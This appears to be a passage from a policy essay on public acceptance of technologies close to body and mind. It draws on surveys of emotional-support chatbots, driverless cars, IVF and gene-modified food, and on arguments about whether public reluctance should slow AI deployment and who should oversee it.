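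Finally, people can start using AI for emotional support without clearly deciding to. A brain implant requires a consultation, a consent form and an operation, and each gives the patient a chance to refuse. A chatbot may already be on the phone for other reasons. Someone might use it to draft a message to her sister, then ask whether the message is fair, and end up talking about the quarrel that led to it, without ever deciding to confide in a machine. If emotional use often begins this way, some of the 72% who would never consider AI for therapy may already do something close to it. A survey could measure how many by asking the same people about "therapy" and about specific conversations like this one.

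People who disapprove of emotional AI can still experience it through a tool they accepted for something else. This makes emotional support an exception to the feedback loop that Eriksson and colleagues proposed, in which people mostly try the uses they already accept. It is also hard for a law on AI therapy to define what it covers when the same tool has other uses.

The emotional intimacy that worries people about these systems may also be part of why they work. *Mental health apps work best when you feel emotionally close* (Welstead, 2025) describes a University of Sussex analysis of feedback from 4,000 users of a mental health app. Users reported better well-being when they developed emotional intimacy with the AI. People who were already getting better may have grown fonder of the app, so the intimacy may not have caused the improvement. If it did, making the app less intimate would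 also make it less helpful.

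## Driverless cars and IVF: how acceptance changes after introduction

Most of the surveys described so far recorded opinion at a single moment, often about technologies that few respondents had tried. If people get used to a technology once it arrives, their early refusal is a poor guide to whether they will accept it later. Pollsters have asked about driverless cars and in vitro fertilisation (IVF) for long enough to check this. A driverless car can kill its passenger but isn't intimate. In IVF, doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb.

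Opinion can change, or seem to change, for three reasons. People may have good or bad experiences using the technology or watching it work. Its users may be people who already liked it, so they look persuaded although nobody has changed their mind. And the general mood may shift because of news or politics, even among people who have never encountered the technology.

### Yearly surveys of driverless cars

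The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly asks US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. The table combines results reported by Fortune (2017), Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018), Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Teslarati (2024) and InsideEVs.

| Survey | Afraid to ride |
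|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Later in 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018 | 73% |
| Early 2019 | Just over 70% |
| 2021 | 54% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

Fear of driverless cars was lower in 2025 than in early 2017, but it went up and down in between. The 2025 survey had 888 respondents and a margin of error of 4.4 points, according to Kelley Blue Book, so the drop from 66% to 61% could be due to chance. That survey also let people say they were unsure, and 26% did. If the early surveys didn't offer that choice, part of the fall between 2019 and 2021 may come from the change in answer options.

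Too few people have ridden in driverless cars for riding to explain the large swings in fear. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. Even if riding had removed the fear of everyone in that 5%, the national figure would have fallen by only five points. AAA's figure fell by 15 points within 2017 and rose by 13 between 2022 and 2023.

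Other estimates of the share of riders are slightly higher. Batur and Pendyala, in *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, put it at 7% in early 2026, and a Gallup poll from October 2025 put it at 10%. Part of the gap may come from wording. Pew Research Center (2026) asked "Do you ever ride in a driverless car", and someone who had tried one only once might answer no.

In the same Pew survey, 71% of Americans said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, and 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable. Knowing more about the cars doesn't seem to have made people more willing to accept them. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) found that the share of consumers who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% in 2024 to 58% in 2026, while its index of comfort and willingness to buy stayed at 39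 out of 100.

James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* compares Americans' answers to the same Gallup questions in 2018 and 2025. The share who expected driverless cars to be common within five years rose from 19% to 31%, but the share who would own or lease one stayed at 19%. The share who thought roads would be safest with all or mostly human-driven cars rose from 47% to 58%.

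AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers became more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways, but less comfortable with robotaxis (driverless taxis) and self-driving private cars. A driverless train controls its passengers' bodies as much as a driverless car does, so closeness to the body can't explain why the trends differ. Whether a person is inside the car also makes little difference. Batur and Pendyala found that 24.7% of Americans would feel comfortable riding alone in a driverless car, 24.5% driving alongside one, and 22.0% walking or cycling near one.

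### The effect of crashes

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. An AAA survey that spring found that 73% of drivers were afraid of self-driving cars, up from 63% in the previous survey. The timing suggests that the crash raised fear, and the share was still above 70% a year later.

The cause of the 13-point jump in 2023 is less clear. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, pointed to high-profile crashes, according to Teslarati. But many of the best-known crashes of those years involved driver-assistance systems, which a human was supposed to supervise. People may not distinguish these systems from driverless cars. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive without supervision. If people confuse the two, a crash in one company's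 partly automated car can make them more afraid of another company's driverless one.

Acceptance can grow even after a serious accident. In October 2023, a driverless car from the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had hit her, and California suspended Cruise's permits. Yet support for driverless cars in the city was much higher in 2025 than just before the accident. GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) attributes the earlier scepticism partly to incidents involving Cruise. Once Cruise was off the road, residents mostly judged the technology by its competitor Waymo.

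### People who have ridden in one

In Bishop's figures, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5% of people who had never ridden.

Self-selection could in principle explain all of that gap. Riders are 5% of adults, and 40% of them are comfortable, so comfortable riders make up 2% of all adults. Comfortable non-riders make up nearly 5%. If riding never changed anyone's mind, then about 30% of the people who were already comfortable have taken a ride, compared with about 3% of everyone else. Comfortable people would be about nine times as likely to ride, which is believable, since people who are afraid of robotaxis have little reason to order one.

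Riders also differ from other people in traits that are linked to comfort with driverless cars. Batur and Pendyala found that 12.8% of adults aged 25 to 44 had ridden in one, compared with 1.1% of those 65 and over. Among people with a graduate degree, 18.1% had ridden in one, compared with 3.1% of those with some college or an associate degree. People with graduate degrees were also about three times as likely to feel comfortable as people with a high school education or less.

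But selection probably isn't the whole explanation, because attitudes change when researchers question the same people before and after a ride. Feys, Rombaut and Vanhaverbeke (2021) drove 27 people on public roads in a car that steered and braked by itself, and their attitudes towards autonomous vehicles improved. The group was small, and the car was only partly automated. *Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians* (2023) covers 161 people who rode a driverless shuttle. Participants with long commutes or high incomes were wary of the shuttle's comfort at first and became more positive after a successful ride. An uncomfortable ride made attitudes significantly worse.

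Riding in a driverless car seems to change acceptance, but whether acceptance rises or falls depends on how the ride goes. Robotaxi rides mostly go well. JD Power (2024) found that riders rated the experience 8.53 out of 10 on average. That average excludes people too nervous to ride, who might have given lower ratings.

Researchers could use a lottery to measure how riding in a driverless car affects acceptance. They could offer free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers and later survey everyone, including the winners who never used their ride. Winners and losers would, on average, be equally keen at the start and see the same news, so any difference between the groups would come from the offer. The study would still leave out people who would never volunteer.

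### Places where the cars operate

Comparing places reduces selection bias, because most residents didn't choose to have robotaxis on their streets. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports a survey of more than 3,000 US consumers.

| Answer | In Waymo's service areas | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis should be legal | 52% | 34% |
| Parents who would let their under-18s ride in one | 30% | 12% |
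| Women more worried about the safety of driverless cars than about harassment or assault by a human driver | 56% | 69% |

In JD Power's 2024 figures, confidence in riding in a robotaxi was 76% among people who had ridden in one, 34% among non-riders in robotaxi cities, and 20% among non-riders in the general population. The gap of about 42 points between the first two groups reflects both the experience of riding and self-selection. The gap of about 14 points between the two groups of non-riders is associated with living near the cars. It is less affected by self-selection, but companies chose the cities and may have started where people already favored the technology.

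The best evidence that familiarity helps comes from polls of San Francisco voters. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports that support for letting driverless vehicles carry passengers in the city rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, while opposition fell from 51% to 29%. A national shift in attitudes can't explain most of this change, since the share of people who reported fear in AAA's surveys fell by only seven points between 2023 and 2025. Self-selection can't explain it either, because both polls aimed to represent all the city's voters, whether or not they had ridden in a driverless vehicle.

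GrowSF is a political group that favours robotaxis, but bias can't easily explain the size of the change, because both polls come from the same group. Supporters' reasons also suggest that experience played a part. Asked to explain their view in their own words, 30% said the cars were safer than human drivers and 18% said the service was dependable or efficient, while 12% said it was the way of the future.

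A later San Francisco Chronicle poll, which Mass Transit republished in 2026, found that 42% of 1,077 voters considered self-driving cars a good thing, 18% a bad thing, and 39% had mixed feelings. Support may not have fallen from the 67% in GrowSF's poll, because GrowSF's question had no middle option. The Chronicle poll also came after hundreds of Waymo cars stalled at intersections during power cuts in December. Support still varied with politics, with 54% of moderates and 25% of progressives in favour.

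Having a driverless car service nearby isn't enough to make people accept it. In Los Angeles County, where Waymo covers only some areas, most residents remain sceptical about safety, and only 5% of 1,280 people surveyed in spring 2026 had recently used a driverless ride service (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026). In Toronto, which has no such service yet, a November 2026 poll found people willing to let Waymo test its cars only if a human stayed behind the wheel (Wilson, 2026, *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey*).

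People may also start to use a service without thinking better of the company. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during 2026 while the share who would consider using it grew. The use of chatbots for emotional support has similarly spread despite widespread disapproval.

### IVF before and after the first birth

IVF is about as close to the body as a technology can get, because doctors take eggs from a woman and return an embryo that may become her child. It also raised fears of damaged babies and of scientists tampering with the beginning of life. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England on 25 July 1978. The table gives American polls from before and after her birth.

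| Year | Pollster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Harris | A majority thought "test-tube babies" were against God's will |
| August 1978 | Gallup | 60% in favour of IVF, 28% opposed |
| 2013 | Pew | 12% thought IVF morally wrong, 33% morally acceptable, 46% not a moral issue |
| 2024 | Gallup | 82% thought IVF morally acceptable, 10% morally wrong |

The questions differ, so the sizes of the changes are approximate. The 1969 question invited a religious answer, while the 1978 one mentioned couples who couldn't otherwise have a child. Still, opposition seems to have fallen substantially and stayed lower.

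Most Americans already supported IVF within weeks of the first birth, when nobody in the United States had had a baby through it and no law there dealt with it, so neither personal experience nor regulation can explain their support. The successful birth probably explains it, since the newspapers were full of a healthy baby with delighted parents. American views on sex and reproduction had also become more liberal since 1969, which may have helped, but without a poll from early 1978 there is no way to tell how much of the change came before the birth.

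Familiarity explains the later acceptance of IVF better than self-selection does. Self-selection can't explain 82% approval, because most of the people who approve never needed IVF. Millions of IVF children have been born since the procedure was introduced, and 42% of American adults told Pew in 2023 that they had used fertility treatment or knew someone who had, up from 33% five years earlier.

Regulation seems to have mattered less, at least in the United States. Britain set up a public authority to license fertility clinics in 1991. The United States has left much of the field to professional guidelines, but Americans still came to accept IVF. Regulation may still have helped in Britain, or prevented scandals that would have turned people against IVF.

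Seeing healthy children born through IVF can ease the fear that it harms babies, but it doesn't settle what people owe an embryo. After more than 40 years of IVF, only 49% of respondents in the 2024 Gallup poll thought it morally acceptable to destroy frozen embryos left over from the procedure, and 43% thought it wrong.

IVF also had the advantage of giving infertile couples something they had no other way to get, while a robotaxi offers a service that taxis with drivers already provide. Need also seemed to matter most for brain implants, and IVF suggests that a need people can easily imagine may win over even those who don't share it.

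### Gene-modified food

Genetically modified food has been on sale in the United States since 1994, and most Americans have eaten it for years. Yet in Pew surveys, the share who thought it was worse for health than other food rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018.

Exposure alone therefore doesn't bring acceptance. One likely reason is that people can't taste whether ingredients come from genetically modified crops, so they don't notice that they have eaten them safely many times. The main benefits, such as easier weed control, also go to farmers, so shoppers see no gain. By contrast, passengers notice when a robotaxi gets them to their destination safely, and parents can see that IVF has given them a baby.

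### Acceptance of AI after ChatGPT

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made AI familiar to almost everyone within months. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults in January and February 2022, then asked 1,488 the same questions in July and August 2023. They weighted both samples to match the population.

Respondents rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make seven kinds of decision: detecting fake news, setting insurance premiums, granting loans, diagnosing illness, choosing job applicants to interview, ending a therapy, and releasing prisoners. They also chose how each decision should ideally be made. The table shows averages across the seven.

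| Answer | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI not acceptable at all | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| AI definitely acceptable | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Only a human should decide | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Human and AI together | 72.1% | 66.7% |
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |

Average acceptance fell modestly, from about 2.8 to 2.6 on the five-point scale (Cohen's d of roughly −0.13). In both years, most people wanted humans and AI to share the work. The main change was that more people rejected AI outright.

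By the second survey, 96% of the Swiss respondents had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it, yet acceptance had not risen. Using ChatGPT gave people no experience of the decisions they were rating, such as releasing prisoners or setting insurance premiums. Across the hundred uses in the American study, acceptance was more closely linked to experience with the particular use than to general experience with AI. The Swiss respondents had become familiar with AI as a topic, which is closer to having read about driverless cars than to having ridden in one.

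The general mood about AI is a more likely cause. The share of Swiss news articles that mentioned AI roughly tripled, and Baumann and colleagues suggest that stories about its mistakes and biases made people warier, although their study design can't test this. Closeness to the body doesn't explain the change, because outright rejection also rose sharply for fake news detection and insurance premiums. Concern about AI also grew in Britain over a similar period, even though aversion to algorithms was shrinking in experiments.

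The fall was also uneven. People with university degrees kept roughly the same views, while those with less education became more critical. Women's acceptance fell significantly for five of the seven decisions, but men's only for loans. If graduates used chatbots more at work, their good experiences may have offset the bad news. Baumann and colleagues could check this with their existing data by comparing people who had tried ChatGPT with equally educated people who hadn't.

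## Whether low acceptance should slow deployment

### Polls on the speed of AI

In a late September 2026 AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 8% said too slowly, and a quarter said the pace was about right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was too fast.

Other polls from 2026 had similar results. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% of Americans said in February that AI was advancing too quickly, 2% said too slowly, and 16% were unsure. Around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that majorities in every party and age group also said "too quickly."

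King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that 66% of 2,000 UK adults wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. The directors of the two institutes behind the survey read the results differently. Elena Simperl thinks the public wants AI done better, not slower, while Bobby Duffy sees an instinct to move more carefully. The survey question can't show which reading is right, because it mentioned slower development only as a possible downside of regulation.

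These polls also can't show how fast to deploy any particular system. The British survey was mostly about jobs, and someone who thinks chatbots are spreading too fast may want brain implants for paralysed people sooner.

### What reluctance could mean

Reluctance about a particular system could be a sign of harm that safety tests miss, a refusal that deserves respect whatever its reasons, or a sign that few people will use the system. Sippy and colleagues similarly argue that studying attitudes to AI can help improve design, predict adoption and show which rules the public will accept. The table shows what each kind of reluctance implies.

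| What the reluctance is | Example | What it implies for pace |
|---|---|---|
| A warning of harm | Families fear that a care robot will leave a parent lonely, but its trials only count falls | Pause to measure the feared harm, and go ahead if it doesn't appear |
| A refusal that deserves respect | A patient doesn't want a machine in their brain, however safe it is | No delay for people who want it, but a right to refuse and a good alternative |
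| A forecast of poor uptake | Few people say they would ride in a driverless car | Start small, and expand if people use it |

Respecting refusals is harder when people can't avoid a system. A patient can decline an implant without affecting anyone else's access to one, but a pedestrian can't opt out of sharing the street with driverless cars. Respecting refusals may then mean a slower release for everyone.

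Forecasts of poor uptake can also be wrong. Support for driverless cars in San Francisco rose by more than 20 points in under two years while the cars were on its streets. Kathy Peach, a director at the British innovation foundation Nesta, predicts that the UK government's plan for adopting AI is "bound to fail unless there's public support", but that support could also grow as the plan is carried out. Even a correct forecast is mainly a reason for a company to invest less, not for a regulator to keep the system from the few people who want it.

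Polls often don't show which kind of reluctance they have measured. In a poll of 2,050 UK adults, 41% thought AI was dangerous and shouldn't be used in the public sector, according to *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025). But *Giving the public a seat at the table on AI decision* (Peach) describes the same 41% as finding it "dangerous or unproven". People who think a system is dangerous may want it stopped, while those who think it is unproven may only want better evidence.

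### The case for going slower near body and mind

Mistakes are harder to undo when AI is close to the body or mind. A company can correct faulty office software overnight, but removing an implant takes another operation and may not reverse its effects on the brain. If a fault appears only three years after surgery, a company that implants 100 people a year will have exposed about 300 by then, while one that implants 10,000 a year will have exposed about 30,000.

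Systems close to the mind can also change the judgement people would use to notice a mistake. Someone whose implant makes them unusually calm may not worry about the change. In the King's College London survey, 60% thought AI had harmed other people's ability to think, but only 27% thought it had harmed their own. Either people exaggerate the harm to others or many don't notice it in themselves. A slower release gives relatives, doctors and researchers time to compare users with people who don't use the system.

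The other danger is that widespread use of brain chips would put pressure on people who decline them. Lawmakers can protect these people more easily before the chips become common.

None of these arguments depends on whether the public likes the system. They would apply equally to an implant that everybody wanted.

### The case against waiting

Delay harms the people the system would have helped. A healthy survey respondent loses nothing if a speech implant arrives a year late, but someone with ALS may spend that year unable to talk. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can identify which patients would have had the implant.

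A majority's unease also seems a poor reason to stop a patient who understands the risks and consents. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2004), in *Hiding from humanity*, describes John Stuart Mill's principle that society has no right to use the law against personal conduct that harms nobody else. By this principle, the large majority of Americans who wouldn't want a chip for faster thinking have no right to ban one for the minority who would. They could still object to paying for it through taxes or to employers requiring it.

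Reluctance may also be just a preference for whatever already exists. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, call this status quo bias when it leads people to misjudge which option is better. They cite a study in which Californian electricity customers, some with reliable service and some with unreliable service, chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of those with reliable service chose to keep it, and 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among customers with unreliable service, 58% kept what they had and 6% chose the reliable option.

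To detect this bias, Bostrom and Ord propose reversing the question. If someone thinks that safely raising everybody's intelligence would make the world worse, we can ask them whether lowering it would make the world better. If they say no, they must believe that intelligence is already at about the best possible level. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so they need to explain why they believe it.

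The reversal test doesn't rule out good reasons for reluctance about real implants. It assumes a medically safe enhancement, while most Americans expect brain chips to come into use before anyone fully understands their health effects. It also covers only long-term consequences, so some enhancements could still be wrong for other reasons. LessWrong's *Reversal test* quotes Bostrom and Ord's concession that people sometimes have good reasons to prefer the status quo.

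### A year's delay compared with a failed launch

Even someone who cares only about patients might delay a useful system if a bad launch could put people off for years. A simple calculation shows when waiting makes sense.

Breast screening gives a realistic idea of how much difference AI can make. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned women to AI-supported or standard reading of their X-rays. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading found 5.0, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

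The numbers in this example are invented. A country screens a million people a year and finds five cancers per 1,000. With a new AI tool it would find six, so delaying the tool by a year means missing 1,000 cancers that screening could have caught. But suppose the launch goes badly, perhaps because patients learn from the news that no doctor checks the scans, and 5% of them stay away for five years. Screening would then miss 300 cancers a year among those 50,000 people, or 1,500 in total.

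The table shows how likely a failed launch must be before a year's delay does more good than harm, counted in cancers. The third column gives this threshold if the delay removes all risk of failure, and the last column gives it if the delay halves the risk.

| People who stay away for five years | Cancers missed after a failed launch | Delay worthwhile if the chance of failure is above | The same, if delay only halves the risk |
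|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,500 | 67% | Never worthwhile |
| 10% | 3,000 | 33% | 67% |
| 20% | 6,000 | 17% | 33% |

In this example, delay does more good than harm only if failure is fairly likely, would put off many people, and becomes much less likely during the extra year. Simply waiting a year would probably achieve nothing, so the country would have to use the time to test the tool, consult patients or put doctors back in charge of the results. Launching in half of the country first would reduce the number of cancers missed because of the delay to 500 and show whether people stay away, although bad news from that half could still spread to the other.

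The calculation leaves out false alarms and the treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm. It also needs the chance of failure, which acceptability ratings don't provide. A survey can show that many people dislike a tool without showing how many would miss an appointment because of it.

### Repugnance as a guide

Some people object to a technology because it feels deeply wrong, even if they can't explain why. The American bioethicist Leon Kass defended such feelings in a 1997 magazine article, published soon after scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep, and in a longer version, *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998). He concedes that revulsion is not an argument and that people now accept some things that used to repel them. But he thinks that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a "deep wisdom" that reason can't fully put into words. He argues that few people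 can fully explain their horror at incest or cannibalism, and that this doesn't make the horror suspect. He therefore treats the widespread revulsion at human cloning as evidence against it, and thinks anyone who dismisses that revulsion as timidity or superstition has to justify doing so.

Kass also thinks that films, jokes and earlier technologies such as IVF have weakened people's resistance to the idea of cloning. If that is right, growing acceptance after a launch doesn't prove that the early critics were wrong.

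Nussbaum replies that most of Kass's examples harm someone who hasn't consented. That harm explains why murder, rape and a father's incest with his daughter are wrong, without any appeal to disgust. Disgust has also led people to condemn Jews, mixed-race couples and gay men. Kass must either defend those reactions or find a way to tell good disgust from bad, in which case lawmakers could rely on that test instead of disgust.

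Nussbaum also cites research by the psychologist Paul Rozin, who found that disgust differs from a sense of danger. People will eat a poisonous mushroom once the poison is gone, but they refuse a cockroach even when it is sterile. In *Discussing Disgust*, an interview with Sanchez, Nussbaum said that anger gives people reasons they can use to persuade others, but disgust doesn't. Disgust can still be a useful rough guide when there is no time to investigate, for example when milk smells bad.

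Neither Kass nor Nussbaum was writing about enhancement implants, but their arguments can be applied to such devices. Most Americans told Pew that widespread use of brain chips for faster thinking would cross a line. If this feeling is repugnance, Kass's argument puts the burden of proof on those who want the chips. Yet about three in four favoured brain chips for paralysed people, so most people don't seem to find a machine in the brain repugnant in itself. Their objection must be to the purpose, which would fit Kass's complaint that people treat their bodies as "mere instruments" of their wills.

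One way to separate fear from disgust, as with Rozin's mushroom and cockroach, is to remove the danger and see whether people still object. Pew partly did this by asking about chips that needed no surgery. About half of respondents said this would make the chips more acceptable, so danger was at least part of their objection. Over a third said it would make no difference. Some of them may be disgusted by the chip, as people are by even a harmless cockroach, but others may be worried about inequality or may not have minded the surgery.

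Nussbaum's argument rules out banning an implant just because it disgusts people. It still allows rules against employers pressuring staff to get one, because people can recognise that harm whether or not they find implants disgusting.

Nussbaum has the stronger argument. Kass also gives ordinary reasons against cloning, such as that it risks deformities and that a cloned child can't consent, and these would count even if nobody found cloning repugnant. Repugnance can justify looking for harm, but if nobody finds any, it is a poor reason to keep an implant from willing patients.

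### When users run ahead of the evidence

Public enthusiasm can also be misleading. About one in ten US adults, or roughly 25 million people, use chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), even though most adults think AI is advancing too quickly. Nobody had to show first that general-purpose chatbots were safe for this use. Brain implants have had years of trials with a few dozen patients. If regulators based the speed of deployment on public acceptance, they would hold back implants, even though implants have been tested more carefully.

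People's willingness to use a system doesn't show that they have checked it. In the King's College London study, most university students who used AI had run into problems such as factual errors and invented sources, but only 43% said they usually or always checked its output before using it. Emotional support is harder to check than an essay because there is often no right answer to compare it with.

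Public acceptance alone shouldn't determine how quickly AI is deployed. A brain implant that restores speech shouldn't have to wait until healthy people like the idea, and a popular chatbot companion still needs testing. Acceptance surveys are more useful for deciding what to test and whom to protect.

### Ways to control the pace

Staged trials let a system spread as the evidence grows. The MASAI researchers published a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women before they had their full results, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. AI-supported reading found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for standard reading, and both had a false alarm rate of 1.5%. The difference in cancers could just about have been due to chance, but the analysis gave evidence that AI wasn't making detection worse, which was the main question at that stage. A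 staged trial of an emotional support chatbot would also have to track dependence and changes in mood, probably for longer.

Developers can also offer therapy before enhancement. Patients with serious conditions have the most to gain, so they have better reason to accept unknown risks. The public also prefers this order. China has in effect done this by approving its first commercial brain implant only for people with spinal cord injuries. But patients then bear the early risks for healthy people who may benefit later. Trials in patients also can't show how a healthy brain would respond, so enhancement would still need its own trials.

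Another option is to release reversible versions first. A company could sell a headband before an implant, and a care home could try robots alongside its human carers before it dismisses anyone. A home that has let its staff go can't easily get them back, even if it can switch off the robots. But a reversible version can be a poor test of a permanent one. An EEG cap picks up a blurred signal, so an implant might work even if the cap fails.

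Finally, public bodies can ask people to assess a tool before adopting it. Nesta first tried this with 144 people in May and June 2025, calling it a test of "social readiness". Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* describes the second round, in which 137 people, 36 of them receiving social care, discussed Magic Notes. It records social workers' meetings and drafts summaries for them to correct. The participants met in 18 small groups, learned about the tool and its risks, and voted on whether social workers should use it and under what conditions. Nesta then summarised the results on a label for councils.

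Among the general public, 83% felt positive about the tool and 89% thought human oversight was necessary. The share of all participants who trusted public bodies to use AI responsibly rose from 46% to 58% during the process. This increase may partly reflect a favourable presentation, because there was no comparison group and participants heard that 93% of social workers in pilot studies valued the tool. Nobody measured whether the increase lasted.

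The label applies only to the tool in its current form. If the developer, Beam, removed the human check or let the tool recommend who should receive care, the tool would need a new assessment. This lets councils accept a modest use without accepting the more powerful ones that might follow.

The timing of Nesta's public consultation was less sensible, since more than 100 councils were already piloting Magic Notes. Several groups said the discussion should have come first. In Nesta's polling, 77% of UK adults thought it important or essential to consult the public before introducing an AI tool in social care.

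Nesta also promotes the process as a way to build public confidence, which is a different aim from finding out whether a tool should go ahead. The process can guide the pace of deployment only if councils are prepared to delay or drop a tool that participants reject. Note-taking software is also an easier case than a robot that washes people or a mental health chatbot. The assessment would be more useful if it took place before any council had bought the system.

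## Who should oversee AI close to body and mind

If public acceptance alone shouldn't determine how fast brain implants or chatbot companions spread, someone has to decide on other grounds. Regulators, companies, doctors, patients and voters all have some claim to decide, and whoever does will sometimes disappoint the others. A patient may wait longer for an implant than she wants, or a city may get robotaxis that most of its residents don't want.

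### Popularity and legitimacy

Oversight is legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept it, even when a decision goes against them. Political scientists usually name three sources of legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf distinguished "input" legitimacy, which depends on who has a say, from "output" legitimacy, which depends on whether the results are good. Vivien Schmidt later added "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on whether the procedure is fair and open.

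A decision's legitimacy is separate from its popularity. Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to approve a popular mental health chatbot. If it publishes its evidence, listens to users and lets the developer appeal, a refusal can be legitimate even if most users resent it. If it approves the chatbot after private meetings with the developer, the approval isn't legitimate, however many people welcome it.

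Public support can still matter because it can affect results. *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, a small British pilot study, treats public support as an indication of whether using AI this way would be democratically legitimate. It also points out that public approval of the rules may affect how many people donate organs, so a distrusted system could have fewer livers to allocate. But majority support would do little for a patient whom the system wrongly ranked low and who can't find out why.

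### What people want from oversight

In the British survey of eight uses, the Ada Lovelace Institute also asked what would make people more comfortable with AI. Of those surveyed, 72% chose laws and regulation, 65% chose procedures for appealing against AI decisions, and 61% chose information on how an AI system had made a decision about them. The support for appeals and explanations suggests that people care about fair procedure as well as results.

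Comfort isn't the same as legitimacy, though. An appeals procedure that never overturned a decision might still reassure people who never needed it.

The same respondents cared much more about explanations than accuracy. Of them, 62% thought an explanation should always accompany a decision, including 37% who thought humans should always make the decisions. Only 8% thought accuracy mattered more than an explanation. This seems to conflict with the American experiment on diagnosing a rash, where the AI's performance influenced people's choices most. But the British question was about automated decisions in general, and people may care more about accuracy when they imagine being ill.

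More than 75% of the British respondents thought it very important for the government or independent regulators, and not just private companies, to hold safety powers over AI. The Institute asked about the powers to stop the use of a harmful product, monitor risks, set safety standards, and get safety information from developers. Of the respondents, 88% thought the power to stop a product that could seriously harm the public was important.

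However, when asked who should be most responsible for the safe use of AI, people were as likely to choose the companies that develop it as an independent regulator (58% each). People under 45 leaned towards companies and those over 55 towards regulators. The Institute thinks this may reflect how much each age group trusts these organisations, but someone can also hold a company responsible because they don't trust it.

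Half of the respondents didn't feel that decisions about AI represented their views and values, while 27% did. The share who felt unrepresented was 40% among people aged 18 to 24 and 57% among those aged 65 to 74, who are likely to need robotic care sooner.

### What people think after discussing it

Many survey respondents are judging systems they have never heard of. Only 24% of the British respondents had heard of robotic care assistants and 18% of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare, but respondents rated both. Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, are meant to address this. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, let them learn about and discuss an issue, then survey them again. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the aim is to find out what the public would think with more time and resources to consider the issue.

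*The credibility crisis and democratic governance* describes a typical version, with 200 to 300 people in groups of about 15. Experts or advocates of different views prepare information packs, moderators try to get everyone to contribute, and participants ask a panel of experts their remaining questions.

Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, including Fishkin, tested the method in Norway in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (2024). Participants considered whether public authorities should use AI to decide which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, where to settle refugees, and which prisoners to release on parole.

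The researchers drew 24,001 people at random and recruited 207 of them. At events in June and September 2022, 118 of them read about the topic, discussed it in randomly formed groups and questioned experts. The other 89 were the comparison group. The table gives average support on a scale from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), with figures from the study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024).

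| AI helps decide | Deliberated: before | Deliberated: after | Comparison group: before | Comparison group: after | Extra rise from deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to invite to a sick-leave meeting | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 | 0.8 |
| Where to settle refugees | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 | 0.9 |
| Whom to release on parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 | 1.0 |

Deliberation raised support by a Cohen's d of roughly 0.55 to 0.7, a medium effect. For AI in parole decisions, it turned slight opposition into slight support, so a one-off survey without deliberation would have given a different answer.

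Learning about AI in other ways doesn't always make people more accepting of it. Swiss adults became less accepting of AI between 2022 and 2023, including in decisions about releasing prisoners, although almost all of them had heard of ChatGPT by then. The Norwegians, by contrast, learned about the specific decisions they were judging and could question experts about their doubts.

Fewer than 1% of the people drawn took part, and 61% of participants had a higher education, compared with 37% of everyone drawn. The comparison group came from the same volunteers, so this doesn't undermine the effect of deliberation on them, but people unwilling to spend a day discussing AI might react differently. None of the three uses is close to body or mind, either. Information can correct a mistaken belief that a care robot is unsafe, but it may do little to persuade people who understand the robot well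 and still want a human carer.

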